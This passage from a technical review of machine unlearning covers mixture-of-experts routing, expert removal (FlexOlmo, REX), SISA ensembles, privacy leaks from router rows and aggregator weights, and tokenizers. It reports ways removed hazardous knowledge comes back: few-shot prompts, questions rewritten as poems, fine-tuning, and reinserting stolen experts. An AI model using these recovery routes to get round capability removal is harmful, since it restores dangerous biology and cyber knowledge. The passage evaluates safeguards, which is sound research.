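Zhu and colleagues describe the recovery rate in the last column as the fraction of forgotten queries that forcing recovered. But their appendix defines it as the difference between the two accuracies, so the figures are percentage points. The version with no constraint got 74% of questions wrong under its own routing, so its net gain of 11 points is about 15% of those questions. The accuracies in the first column match those on the full test, so the subtraction may compare somewhat different sets of questions.

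This is direct evidence that ordinary unlearning left some knowledge in experts that the router had stopped selecting. An attacker may be able to recover it without access to the router. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised the unconstrained version's accuracy to 0.38, and rewriting the questions as poems raised it to 0.37. With GRIP, the same attacks reached only 0.28 and 0.29.

Zhuang and colleagues had tested SEUF with a different attack, which optimizes the wording of a prompt to make the model comply. It recovered nothing, and the chosen expert stayed at the top of the router's ranking. That attack lets the router choose the experts, so it can easily miss knowledge stored in experts that the router no longer selects.

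The two groups also disagree about whether to train one expert or many. At the same level of forgetting, Zhuang and colleagues kept an MMLU score of 0.510 when they trained one expert, 0.465 with six experts in the same layer and 0.257 with six across different layers. Zhu and colleagues tested each combination of penalty or projection with one expert or all of them:

| Router constraint | Experts trained | MMLU | Gain from original routing |
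|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | One (SEUF) | 0.58 | 8 points |
| Penalty | All | 0.47 | 7 points |
| Projection | One | 0.60 | 7 points |
| Projection | All (GRIP) | 0.65 | 3 points |

With only a penalty on the router, training more experts lowers the MMLU score, consistent with Zhuang and colleagues' result. Training all the experts with GRIP's projection raises the score and leaves less of the removed knowledge recoverable. The single-expert rule therefore looks like a way to limit the damage from unstable routing rather than a sign that one expert holds all the knowledge.

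A model can score low on the forced-routing test and still retain the knowledge. The test restores the choice of experts but not the vectors they receive, which RMU is designed to scramble. An expert with intact knowledge may therefore fail because of its input. For the same reason, the 11 points probably underestimate what remained in the unconstrained version.

Further training can reveal much more. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) used RMU to cut the accuracy of another mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on the biology part of WMDP from 83.2% to 44.1%. After they fine-tuned it on ordinary instructions with the life-science material removed, accuracy rose to 78.3%. On the cybersecurity part, accuracy fell from 57.6% to 27.5% after RMU and recovered to 40.6% after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also changes experts and other weights, so these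 figures don't measure how much knowledge the router had hidden. Jin and colleagues avoid most of the rebound by moving the knowledge into new experts and deleting those experts.

GRIP's second variant needs its own forced-routing test, because Zhu and colleagues report forced-routing results only for the first. In the second variant, unlearning can freely change the forget set's routing until the repair at the end. The repair may send the forget set's questions back to their original experts, in which case the normal WMDP score, 0.28 with RMU, already reflects the knowledge left in those experts. But GRIP fits the repair to the retain set, which doesn't ensure that the forget set's original routing is restored.

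### Experts that retained text seldom reaches

Unstable routing is one explanation for the loss of general ability. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, found another that applies even before the routing changes. The experts that process most of the forget set often process little of the retain set, especially if the retain set is general text such as Wikipedia articles. Unlearning then damages these experts, and they get little training on the retain set to protect their other abilities.

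They show this by splitting up the gradient of the gradient-difference objective. Let pᶠ be the share of forget-set tokens that reach an expert and pʳ the share of retain-set tokens that do. If gᶠ and gʳ are the average gradients from those tokens, the expert's total gradient is

−pᶠ gᶠ + λ pʳ gʳ.

Suppose an expert processes 30% of the forget set's tokens and 2% of the retain set's. With λ = 1 and average gradients of similar size, the pressure to forget is 15 times as strong as the pressure to retain. Setting λ to 15 would balance this expert, but in an expert that processes 30% of both sets, the pressure to retain would then be 15 times as strong as the pressure to forget, so no single value of λ balances both experts.

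Xie and colleagues' method, TRACE, gives individual retained tokens more weight instead. It first uses a standard outlier rule to select experts with unusually high pᶠ, and trains only those. It then increases the weight of retained tokens that reach these experts, to bring the weighted pʳ closer to pᶠ. In the example, 20 of every 1,000 retained tokens reach the first expert, and each would need a weight of 15 for a perfect match. TRACE also penalizes weights far from 1, so the match is usually only partial.

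On Qwen1.5-MoE, TRACE kept an MMLU score of 0.582, close to the original 0.595, while SEUF scored 0.492 in the same tests. Average accuracy on the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP was near chance for both, at 0.271 with TRACE and 0.261 with SEUF.

Most of the improvement came from training fewer experts. After plain gradient difference, the model scored 0.230 on MMLU. Restricting training to the selected experts raised the score to 0.573, and the new token weights added less than 0.01. The weights helped more on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, where they raised MMLU from 0.534 to 0.554, and on a benchmark for unlearning the text of the Harry Potter books.

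These results help explain why freezing the router failed. Zhu and colleagues froze the router but still trained the experts throughout the model, including ones with little connection to the forget set. TRACE leaves the routers and most experts unchanged and keeps nearly all of the model's general ability. But WMDP and MMLU scores don't measure whether the hazardous answers would return under the original routing or after fine-tuning, so TRACE's advantage is that it preserves ability, and erasure remains unproven.

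### A trace in the router itself

The methods so far try to preserve the original routing. That is reasonable when the request is to remove a capability, since the router alone can't produce instructions for attacking a computer. But if the request is to delete data, the forget set's influence on the router is itself a trace of that data, and preserving the routing can preserve the trace.

Researchers have shown that routing can reveal training data, but the evidence is indirect. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Routing Reveals Membership*, fine-tuned three mixture-of-experts models on three kinds of text and tried to identify the fine-tuning examples. At a false-positive rate of 1%, adding a record of how heavily each example used each expert identified between 2.7 and 9.4 percentage points more members than the models' outputs alone. (Such records can also reveal the text of a user's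 prompt.)

Tan and colleagues also found that the signal doesn't have to come from the router's parameters. In one model, a membership test based on the router's scores reached an AUC of 0.661 after two rounds of fine-tuning, whether they had trained the router or frozen it. A frozen router can't learn from the examples, so its scores reflected changes that fine-tuning had made to the vectors reaching it. Replacing the router with a clean copy might therefore not remove the leak.

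The router's own parameters may still hold a trace of the forget data, which Zhu and colleagues raise as a limitation of GRIP. That data helped shape the router during pretraining, so they see no reason to expect a model retrained without it to assign text to the same experts. Suppose a large collection of medical records led the router to send most medical text to expert 12. If someone asks for the records to be deleted, GRIP will keep sending the remaining medical text to expert 12. If a model retrained without the records would have used another expert, a stability of 1 would mean that GRIP had fully preserved the trace.

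GRIP's second variant adds a correction to the unlearned router Θ̃, which gives Θ̃ + ΘXX̃⁺ − Θ̃ = ΘXX̃⁺. Θ̃ cancels out, so GRIP discards whatever unlearning did to the router and builds a new one to reproduce the original scores on retained text.

Zhu and colleagues accept this because retraining a large model from scratch is too expensive, and because they assume that the forget set had little overall influence on the router. That assumption is plausible for one forum thread among trillions of tokens. They acknowledge that it may fail for a forget set that is large or closely related to the retained data.

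Testing the assumption on fine-tuned models would take less compute. For a membership test on MUSE, Zhu and colleagues had already fine-tuned a copy of the model on the retain set alone. A researcher could compare the unlearned model's routing with that copy's instead of the original's, but would need several such copies to measure how much routing varies between runs. If the unlearned model's routing differed from theirs by more than that variation, and in the direction of the original's, the difference would be direct evidence of a trace.

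## Removing whole experts

A developer could remove a dataset's influence by deleting one expert and its row of the router, without changing anything else, if that expert held all of the influence. Ordinary training doesn't produce such an expert. Xie and colleagues observed that forget sets activate many experts in both DeepSeek and Qwen models, and that ordinary unlearning also shifts the routing. The developer therefore has to confine the data to one expert before the model learns it, or move the knowledge there afterwards.

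### One expert for each data owner

FlexOlmo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), confines the data from the start. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FLEXOLMO*, designed it for organizations such as hospitals and banks, which hold useful text but can't share it. Training has four steps:

1. The developer trains an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of public text.
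2. Each data owner takes a copy and turns it into a mixture of two experts. Both experts start as copies of the public model's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately.
3. The owner freezes one of them, the public expert, along with the attention layers, which combine information across tokens. The owner then trains the other expert on its own data for 50 billion tokens.
4. The developer collects the trained experts and places them beside a single public expert.

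The frozen public expert gives the separately trained experts a common reference point. The full method averaged 46.7 on 24 tasks, and a version without this coordinated training averaged 38.8.

Each expert also needs a row in the router. The owner converts a sample S of its documents into vectors with a separate embedding model, E, and starts the row at their mean:

r = (1/|S|) Σ E(d), summed over the documents d in S.

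Shi and colleagues used 1,000 documents per owner and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Each owner then fine-tunes the row together with the expert, while the public expert's row stays frozen. To merge the experts, the developer stacks the rows into one matrix. Nobody has to see more than one owner's data.

The experiments used seven datasets, including news, code and Reddit posts, in place of private data. The merged model has eight experts and 37 billion parameters, and it uses four experts for each token.

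### What happens when an owner opts out

When an owner withdraws, the developer deletes that owner's expert and its router row. Tokens that the router would have sent to the news expert, for example, go to the expert with the next-highest score. The other rows don't change, because their owners trained them without the news data.

The developer has to delete both the expert and its row in the router. Deleting only the row stops the router from selecting the expert, but the weights trained on the news are still in storage. Deleting only the expert leaves the router with a vector built from the owner's documents.

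After both deletions, the model is identical to the one the developer would have assembled if the news owner had never taken part, so this is exact unlearning without retraining. Shi and colleagues promise complete removal of the data, and the way they built this version of FlexOlmo ensures it.

They also deleted the news expert. The score for writing news fell, while scores on multiple-choice, coding and mathematics tasks barely changed. This is weak evidence that the news data is gone. The news score came from another language model, which graded how well FlexOlmo continued the first 32 tokens of an article. The public model, whose training data excluded documents classified as news, already scored 76.0 out of 100, compared with 80.7 for the full model. A model could also get worse at writing news and still have memorized some articles.

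A better test would try to extract the owner's documents before and after the deletion. Shi and colleagues ran an extraction test on the mathematics data, but without deleting the expert. They gave the full model the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 documents, and within ten attempts it closely reproduced 0.7% of them. The public model reproduced 0.1%, though it had never seen the mathematics data, because some openings have an obvious continuation. A successful opt-out should therefore bring the rate down to about 0.1%.

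### What joint router training leaves behind

The guarantee weakens if the developer tunes the router after merging. Each owner trained its row only against the public expert, so the router was never trained to choose between, for example, the news and Reddit experts. As an optional remedy, Shi and colleagues have each owner train a classifier to distinguish its data from public text, using 250,000 documents of each, and pick the public documents that most resemble its own. The developer then trains all the rows together on these documents and other public text. This raised the eight-expert model's average score from 51.3 to 52.4.

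The tuning uses no private text, but the owners picked the public documents based on their private text. Tuning on those documents changes every row, including the public expert's, while the news expert is competing for tokens. If the news owner later withdraws, deleting the news row leaves these changes in the other seven. The remaining influence is probably small, but the deletion is no longer exact. To restore the guarantee, the developer could save the untuned rows and repeat the tuning without the news owner, which would take up to 5 billion tokens of training. Ai2's release page, *Flex-public-7B-1T*, lists the released version as "without router training", so that version doesn't have this problem.

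### What a router row reveals about one record

A router row can also disclose information while the owner is still taking part. Jiang, Chen and Pan (2026), in *MetaMoE*, object that FlexOlmo's rows expose the mean embedding of the private data. They measure the exposure of a single record by sensitivity, the furthest the mean can move when someone replaces one record. If no embedding is longer than B, replacing record x with x′ moves a mean of N records by

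‖E(x′) − E(x)‖ ÷ N ≤ 2B/N,

because two vectors of length B are at most 2B apart. In MetaMoE, their own method, each owner averages its N private records with m public ones, which lowers the bound to 2B/(N + m). They set m to 500. With B = 1, the bounds are:

| Private records (N) | Private data only: 2/N | With 500 public records: 2/(N + 500) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.0038 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.0013 |
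| 1,000,000 | 0.000002 | 0.000002 |

Mixing in public data lowers the bound 26-fold for 20 records and makes almost no difference for a million. FlexOlmo always falls in the table's middle row, however large the dataset, because each owner takes the mean over only 1,000 documents. The bound covers only the starting value of FlexOlmo's router rows. Owners fine-tune these rows before sharing them, so the developer doesn't receive the mean, and after fine-tuning one record could change a row by more than 2B/N.

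A mean embedding mostly reveals what kind of text the owner has. But someone who has the means from before and after a deletion can recover the deleted document's embedding by the same kind of subtraction that revealed the 80-year-old's age.

Someone who already has a document can also test whether it was in the sample by taking the dot product of its embedding with the mean. Suppose that embeddings have length 1 and point in random directions in 4,096 dimensions. Membership raises the dot product by 1/N, while the other records add noise of about 1/√(4,096 × N). The test would have an AUC of about 0.92 for 1,000 records and 0.52 for a million. A shift of at most 0.002 may therefore still reveal membership, because an attacker can combine weak evidence from many coordinates. Real embeddings vary in far fewer independent directions, which makes the test weaker. With only 100 directions, the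 AUC for 1,000 records would be 0.59. Adding enough noise to the mean would give a differential privacy guarantee, but MetaMoE adds no noise.

Jiang and colleagues also argue that nobody can recover the private mean from MetaMoE's vector without knowing N, which owners keep secret. If e is the shared vector, their formula rearranges to

private mean = e + (m/N) × (e − public mean).

An attacker can try plausible values of N. Suppose one coordinate is 0.50 in e and 0.20 in the public mean. The private value is 0.515 if N is 10,000 and 0.503 if N is 50,000, so a rough guess of N is enough unless the dataset is small.

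Their sensitivity proof also has a gap, because it treats the embedding model as fixed. MetaMoE computes the embeddings with layers that the owner has just fine-tuned on the private records, so replacing one record changes those layers and therefore every term in the mean. Jiang and colleagues also claim that the list of selected public documents carries no private information, although a classifier trained on the private data helped choose them. A hospital's list full of articles about one rare disease would reveal something about the hospital's patients.

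MetaMoE is also less suitable than FlexOlmo for deletion, because its last step trains the router and all the experts together on every owner's selected public documents. Each owner's data can therefore influence the other owners' experts, and deleting one expert doesn't remove that influence.

### Moving a capability into removable experts

FlexOlmo's approach requires the developer to separate the data before training on it. Jin and colleagues' method, REX, starts from a finished model whose hazardous knowledge is spread across its parameters. It builds on gradient routing, which limits the parameters that each kind of data can change, and has four main steps:

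1. In each layer, the developer finds the eight experts that the router selects more often for hazardous text than for general text, by the largest margin. The developer adds copies of them and of their router rows, and weakens the originals by multiplying them by a factor between 0.3 and 0.7.
2. The developer trains the model on both kinds of text. Among the experts, hazardous text can change only the new ones. General text can change only the original ones, and the model has to process it without the new experts. Both kinds of text change the router, and added penalties push hazardous text towards the new experts and general text away from them.
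3. The developer removes the new experts and their router rows from the model and stores them separately.
4. The developer applies RMU to the experts that remain in three early layers, which scrambles the model's internal vectors for hazardous text.

Jin and colleagues tested REX on three models and two subjects. In four of the six combinations, they kept the new experts, which were copies of the originals, fixed during the second step. These copies learned nothing, so "relocation" here means that the originals lost knowledge the copies still had.

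The table shows accuracy on WMDP after each step, in percent. Guessing scores 25%.

| Stage | Qwen3.5, biology | Intern-S2, biology | Gemma 4, biology | Qwen3.5, cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 | 57.6 |
| After relocation | 81.8 | 79.4 | 76.2 | 57.6 |
| New experts removed | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 | 43.2 |
| Remaining experts cleaned | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 | 28.2 |
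| Removed experts put back | 80.8 | 61.9 | 71.0 | 46.5 |
| Fine-tuned with them in place | 81.7 | 78.6 | 76.4 | 50.3 |
| New experts removed again | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 | 27.3 |

The drop after the first removal comes from these particular experts. When Jin and colleagues instead removed eight random original experts from each layer of Intern-S2, biology accuracy stayed at 78.9%. But removing the new experts left Qwen3.5 with much of its biology accuracy. It still scored 62.9%, which is 65% of its original accuracy above chance.

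Some of the remaining knowledge is in the original experts, which lost only part of it. Jin and colleagues attribute the rest to parameters that relocation never updates, such as the attention layers and the shared experts. Both process every token, whatever the router selects, so pretraining fitted them to hazardous text along with everything else, and no change to the routing can separate the hazardous knowledge from other knowledge.

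FlexOlmo also freezes its attention layers, but they had never processed the owner's data, so freezing kept that data from affecting them. REX freezes attention layers that had already learned from hazardous text, which preserves whatever they learned. The cleanup step changes the shared experts in three layers but not the attention layers.

On biology, the cleanup lowered accuracy more than removing the experts did, but much of its effect was suppression. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the cleaned Qwen3.5 on ordinary instructions without putting the experts back, biology accuracy rose from 32.4% to 63.0%, almost exactly its level before the cleanup. Intern-S2 also returned to its earlier level, while Gemma 4 recovered only to 55.7%. The lower figures in the table's last row depend on putting the removed experts back during fine-tuning, so that they absorb most of what the model relearns,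 but someone who downloads the public model doesn't have those experts.

REX also removes some harmless knowledge. After the cleanup, Qwen3.5's accuracy on the biology and health subjects in MMLU fell from 86.9% to 66.9%, while its accuracy on the other subjects fell from 81.7% to 79.0%.

Jin and colleagues keep the removed experts and router rows so that a developer can offer the full model to authorized users. Putting them back raised Qwen3.5's biology accuracy from 32.4% to 80.8%, which restored nearly all of the capability. Anyone who steals them along with a copy of the cleaned model could do the same.

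### When deleting a module deletes the data

Deleting a module deletes its data only if the data influenced nothing else in the system. FlexOlmo meets this condition when the developer skips joint router training. REX does not meet it because hazardous text helped to fit the attention layers and original experts during pretraining. Relocation then used more hazardous text to adjust router rows that remain after the deletion. REX can be a good way to reduce a capability, but it can't fulfil a request to erase documents.

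Averaged layers can also retain a deleted module's influence. *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026) describes a method that merges separately trained models by keeping their feed-forward layers as experts and averaging their other parameters. Suppose an attention weight is 1, 2 and 6 in three models, so the merged model uses 3. Deleting the third model's expert leaves the weight at 3, although the other two models average 1.5. The paper recommends keeping the full average unless the developer needs perfect unlearning, which also requires changing the average.

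FlexOlmo's guarantee applies to a whole dataset. If a publisher withdraws a single article, the developer has to discard the entire news expert or ask the publisher to retrain it on the other articles. The guarantee also requires a known link between each dataset and its expert. Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026) describes a newer project, EMO, in which experts develop their own specialties during training. That may produce better specialists, but a data owner could no longer identify one expert that contains all the influence of its data.

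Opting out can also mean switching an expert off without deleting it. Ai2 (2025) quotes its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, as saying that an owner "could just opt out of the system" at inference time (while the model is in use). Switching an expert off may be enough for an owner whose licence excludes one product. It doesn't meet any definition of deletion that covers everything the developer saves, because the expert is still in storage. Ai2 has also published FlexOlmo's weights, including the experts, and it can't delete the copies that other people have downloaded.

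## Ensemble weights and learned aggregators

FlexOlmo keeps each organization's data in its own expert, so a developer can easily delete a whole dataset but not an individual record. An older method, SISA, handles individual records. It splits the training data at random among several complete models and combines their predictions. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the model that learned from it. The aggregator, which combines the predictions, may need retraining too if the developer fitted it to data.

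### How SISA works

Bourtoule and colleagues named SISA after its four parts: sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. Suppose a developer has 12,000 records.

1. Sharding: the developer divides the records at random into, for example, four shards of 3,000.
2. Isolation: each shard trains its own model, and the models never exchange gradients or parameters.
3. Slicing: the developer divides each shard into three slices of 1,000. The model trains on the first slice, then on the first two, then on all three, and the developer saves a checkpoint before adding each slice.
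4. Aggregation: for a new input, each model votes for a label, and the label with the most votes wins.

To delete a record from the third slice of shard 2, the developer loads the checkpoint of shard 2's model from before that slice and repeats the last stage of training without the record. If the record was in the first slice, the developer has to retrain the model from the start and replace its later checkpoints. The other three models were not trained on the record, so they don't change.

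With S shards, one deletion request requires retraining on about 1/S of the data. Slicing reduces the average work further, by a factor of at most 1.5. The savings shrink quickly as requests accumulate. If 60 people ask for deletion at once, their records fall in 19 of 20 shards on average. Bourtoule and colleagues found that SISA stops saving time at about three requests per shard.

The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model learns from less data. With 20 shards, SISA's accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points on two simple datasets. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, its top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct label is among the system's five best guesses) fell by an average of 16.1 points.

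### Fixed and learned aggregation

A majority vote ignores how confident each model is. If three models give "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.45, and the only alternative is "dog", then "dog" wins by two votes to one. If the probabilities are averaged instead, "cat" wins with 0.58. On ImageNet, averaging reduced SISA's loss from 16.1 points to 11.8. Neither rule has parameters fitted to data, so neither needs correcting after a deletion.

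Bourtoule and colleagues require that the aggregation strategy not involve the training data, because otherwise the developer would sometimes have to unlearn the aggregator as well. They tried a learned controller that decides which model to trust for each input, much as a router chooses experts inside a network. It improved accuracy only modestly, and they decided the gain wasn't worth retraining the controller whenever someone deleted a record it had learned from.

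### What an old weight reveals

Suppose a developer has two models that predict a number, a and b, and blends them as b + w(a − b). A weight of 1 uses only model a, and a weight of 0 uses only model b. For each record used to fit w, let y be the true answer, d = a − b and r = y − b. The blend's error is then r − wd, and the weight that minimizes the sum of squared errors is

w = Σdr ÷ Σd².

Here are three records:

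| Record | d | r | d × r | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Sum | | | 5 | 6 |

The weight is 5/6. Without the third record, it would be 1/2. Suppose the third person asks for deletion, and the developer erases the record but leaves the weight at 5/6. Someone who knows the first two records and the third person's d can write

5/6 = (1 + 0 + 2r) ÷ (1 + 1 + 4),

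which gives r = 2. Adding model b's prediction for that person gives the true answer, y.

This attack assumes a lot of knowledge. The attacker needs the fitting formula, the weight, and either the other records or their two sums. To calculate the third d, they also need both models' predictions for the deleted person, as they were when the developer fitted the weight. Only the person's true answer is unknown. An employee with access to the rest of the dataset might be in this position, but a member of the public usually wouldn't be. (Someone who also has the refitted weight needs less, because the other records' values of d are then enough.)

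A large dataset makes the attack harder but may not prevent it. Suppose the developer fitted the weight to a million records with an average d² of 1, and the deleted record's d is 1. If the attacker sees the weight rounded to two decimal places, the recovered r could be off by 5,000. If they see an accurately calculated weight stored as a 32-bit number, rounding changes the recovered r by at most about 0.03.

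Correcting the weight is easy if the deleted record was used only to fit the weight. The developer subtracts 4 from both sums and gets (5 − 4) ÷ (6 − 4) = 1/2. If model a also trained on the record, retraining the model without it can change d for every other record, so the developer has to recalculate both sums.

For the same reason, a weight can hold a trace of a record that wasn't in its fitting data. Suppose the developer fitted the weight to records 1 and 2 only, which gives 1/2. Someone else then deletes a record from model a's shard, and the retrained model changes record 1's d from 1 to 2. Refitting the weight would give (2 × 1 + 1 × 0) ÷ (4 + 1) = 2/5. If the developer keeps 1/2, the weight still reflects what the old model learned from the deleted record.

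### Unlearning systems that learn their weights

Later systems have nevertheless used learned aggregators, partly because they can improve accuracy much more than Bourtoule and colleagues' controller did. *Graph Unlearning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) adapted SISA to graphs such as social networks, where people are nodes joined by links. Its system, GraphEraser, groups related nodes into shards because a random split would cut too many links. It then weights each shard model's predictions by an importance score and adds them up. GraphEraser learns the scores by minimizing the combined prediction's error on a sample of training nodes.

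On a small citation network, one type of model achieved an F1 score (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) of 0.32 with majority voting, 0.59 with averaging and 0.68 with learned scores. Learned scores helped much less when the shard models were already good. On a large network of physicists, another type of model scored 0.919 with majority voting, 0.924 with averaging and 0.926 with learned scores.

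After a deletion, GraphEraser retrains the affected shard's model. Chen and colleagues say that the scores need refitting only if the deleted node was in the sample used to fit them. They recommend a sample of 10% of the training nodes or 1,000 nodes, whichever is smaller. The physics network has about 27,600 training nodes, so about 96% of single-node deletions would leave the scores unchanged. Those scores can still hold a trace of the deleted node, because GraphEraser fitted them to the predictions of the old model, which had learned from that node. The weight that stayed at 1/2 when it should have become 2/5 held a trace in the same way. Refitting took 33 seconds or less on every graph Chen and colleagues tested, so the developer could refit the scores after every deletion.

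GraphEraser also keeps its original grouping of nodes, although the deleted node may have affected how the other nodes were grouped. Chen and colleagues therefore describe their method as approximate. They argue that keeping the grouping is lawful because, under European law, withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier processing unlawful. That rule covers the original calculation of the groups, but it doesn't settle whether a company may keep using them after an erasure request.

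Chen and colleagues checked for a leak with a membership test that had access to the system before and after each deletion. Its AUC was between 0.509 and 0.520 for GraphEraser, and between 0.508 and 0.517 when they regrouped the nodes and retrained everything. The test therefore detected little additional leakage from keeping the old grouping. But it did barely better than guessing in both cases, so it could easily miss a small trace, and it didn't measure leakage from the importance scores separately.

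*Recommendation Unlearning* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents RecEraser, a method for recommendation systems with a more flexible aggregator. A small attention network weights the models differently for different pairs of users and items. *Recommendation Unlearning via Matrix Correction* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that RecEraser retrains both the affected model and the aggregation layer after each deletion. This deals with the stale weights, but it takes time because the aggregation layer trains on all the remaining data. RecEraser also has a pretraining phase that uses all the data, which Liu and colleagues don't list among the parts it retrains.

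*Selective and Collaborative Influence Function for Efficient Recommendation Unlearning* (2023) tested how completely RecEraser deletes data. RecEraser's scores fell from 0.61–0.69 before deletion to 0.49–0.53 afterwards. Fully retrained systems, which contain no trace of the deleted data, scored 0.54–0.59. The result is reassuring about the system as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the attention network's contribution.

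Other designs use aggregators that need less computation to update. UltraRE replaces RecEraser's attention network with logistic regression, a much simpler model, according to *A Survey on Recommendation Unlearning* (2024). *Exact and Efficient Unlearning for Large Language Model-based Recommendation* (2024) weights each shard's model by its performance on validation data held out from training. Deleting a validation record doesn't require retraining any shard, so a developer who checks only the shards would miss the record's influence on the weights.

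Wang, Huai and Wang (2023) object in *Inductive Graph Unlearning* that a learned aggregator must rescore every shard when one changes. Their system, GUIDE, instead scores each shard by how similar it is to the graph on which the system will make predictions. After a deletion, it recalculates only the affected shard's score and rescales the scores. In their tests, this worked about as well as learned scores.

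GUIDE may still keep a different trace. It records how many links each node originally had and generates artificial neighbours to replace those lost in the split. Wang and colleagues make this step independent of later changes in other shards. If Alice deletes her account and her friend Bob is in another shard, Bob's record apparently still has an artificial neighbour in her place.

None of these tests isolates the aggregator. Nobody appears to have deleted a record, left the learned weights unchanged and measured what those weights reveal about the record. The arithmetic proves that a stale weight can leak information about a deleted record, but how much it leaks in a real system is unknown.

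### Deletions that depend on published predictions

Even with a fixed aggregator, SISA's guarantee assumes that people don't choose their deletions in response to the system's outputs. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* gives a realistic example of how this assumption could fail. Security researchers might publish an attack that identifies certain people in the training data, and those people might then ask for deletion. Their requests would depend on the trained models, and therefore on how the developer split the data.

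The paper proves that this can break the guarantee, using models that are simple lookup tables. The dataset contains two copies of every example. The developer puts each copy in one of three shards at random. A shard's model gives the right label for any example in its shard and answers "unknown" for everything else, and the ensemble gives the most common answer. Here is one possible split of three examples:

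| Example | Shards with a copy | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | Right | Right | Unknown | Right |
| B | 1 and 3 | Right | Unknown | Right | Right |
| C | 2 only | Unknown | Right | Unknown | Unknown |

The ensemble is right whenever the two copies are in different shards, which happens with probability 2/3. An adversary who sees only the ensemble's answers can therefore tell which pairs the split separated. They request deletion of every example the ensemble got right, here A and B. SISA removes those copies and retrains the affected models, but C's two copies stay together in shard 2, so the ensemble now gets every remaining example wrong.

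SISA is certain to get every remaining pair wrong. A system retrained from scratch would split the remaining data again, and each pair would end up together with probability 1/3. If m pairs remain, its chance of getting them all wrong is (1/3)ᵐ. With 30 examples at the start, about ten pairs would remain, and the chance would be 1 in 59,049.

The paper's definition of unlearning is a one-sided version of the usual one. It requires that, for any set of possible models,

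Pr[unlearned system] ≤ e^α · Pr[retrained system] + β,

except for unlucky sequences of requests that occur with probability at most γ. When ten pairs remain and β is 1/4, α has to be at least 10.7. Larger datasets push α higher without limit. The theorem therefore concludes that some SISA systems fail for every α whenever β and γ are below 1/4.

No model in this example still contains a deleted record. The systems differ because SISA keeps the old split, and the adversary used that split to choose the deletions. An auditor therefore has to consider the random assignment of records to shards as part of the system's state.

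The same problem appears with ordinary image classifiers. The researchers trained ensembles of two or six neural networks on three datasets and published the individual networks. For each training image, the adversary guessed that it belonged to the shard whose network was most confident in the correct label. The researchers then deleted the images assigned to the first half of the shards. If the system had retrained from scratch, the networks in that half would have been less accurate than the others in 50% of runs. With SISA, they were less accurate in roughly 86% to 99% of runs. The attack worked even when many guesses were wrong. On handwritten digits with two networks, only 54% of the guesses were correct, but the targeted network was less accurate in about 95% of runs.

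### Hiding the split with differential privacy

To repair the guarantee, *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* applies differential privacy to the random choices made in training instead of to people's records. If the published predictions reveal very little about the split, then requests based on those predictions are almost independent of it. The guarantee for requests chosen in advance then still holds, with slightly worse parameters. The method has three parts:

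1. The developer draws each of the k shards independently, including each record with probability 1/k. A record may therefore be in several shards or in none.
2. For each prediction, the aggregator takes a noisy vote, so that changing one model's vote has only a small effect on the probability of any answer.
3. The developer counts the predictions. When they reach a limit, the developer draws new shards and retrains every model.

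If each prediction has a privacy parameter of ε′, and the total allowance is ε and δ, the limit is

ε² ÷ (8 ε′² ln(1/δ)).

Suppose there are 1,000 shards and two possible labels. A standard noisy vote chooses each label with probability proportional to e^(ε′ × votes ÷ 2). If all the shards vote for the same label, ε′ must be about 0.0092 for the noisy vote to return that label 99% of the time. With δ at one in a million and ε at 0.5, the largest value the theorem allows, the developer could publish only 26 predictions before retraining everything.

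The resulting guarantee would also be almost meaningless, because α grows in proportion to ε²k, which is 250 here. Reducing ε lowers α but raises β, which includes a term of about e^(−ε²k/2). Even if the theorem's unstated constants were all 1, reducing that term to 1% would require ε²k to be about 9.2. The unlearned system could then be 10,000 times as likely as a retrained one to produce some outcome. The paper acknowledges that its constants rarely give useful guarantees in realistic settings.

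Less noise may be enough in practice. When the researchers added much less noise to the gradients during training than the theorem requires, they could no longer detect the effect of their attack on the image classifiers in 300 runs, though a better attack might still work. The noise lowered the ensembles' accuracy by 1 to 6 percentage points.

Another option is to remove the randomness, since *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* notes that deterministic methods withstand adaptive requests. A company could assign records to shards by the last digit of an account number and make each shard's training exactly repeatable. Retraining from scratch would then produce the same split and the same models as unlearning. In the lookup-table example, the ensemble could still get every remaining example wrong, but so would the retrained system. Each record's shard must not depend on the other records, which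 rules out GraphEraser's grouping. Chen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't extend to adaptive requests.

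## Tokenizers

A developer can refit an aggregator after every deletion because no other part of the system was trained on its output. Retraining a tokenizer is also quick, but the language model was trained on text split by the old one. Developers therefore have a strong reason to keep the old tokenizer, along with any traces of deleted data in its vocabulary.

### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

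Before merging anything, byte-pair encoding usually splits the training text into words, so that no token crosses a word boundary, and then splits each word into bytes, which in English text are single characters. After each merge, it adds the merge to a list and recounts the pairs, because the new token changes the counts. To process new text, the tokenizer applies the merges in list order.

Suppose a corpus contains "can" five times and "man" four times, and a forum thread adds the username "jl" six times. The developer has room for three merges:

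| Merge | Without the thread | With the thread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a + n (9 uses) | a + n (9 uses) |
| 2 | c + an (5 uses) | j + l (6 uses) |
| 3 | m + an (4 uses) | c + an (5 uses) |

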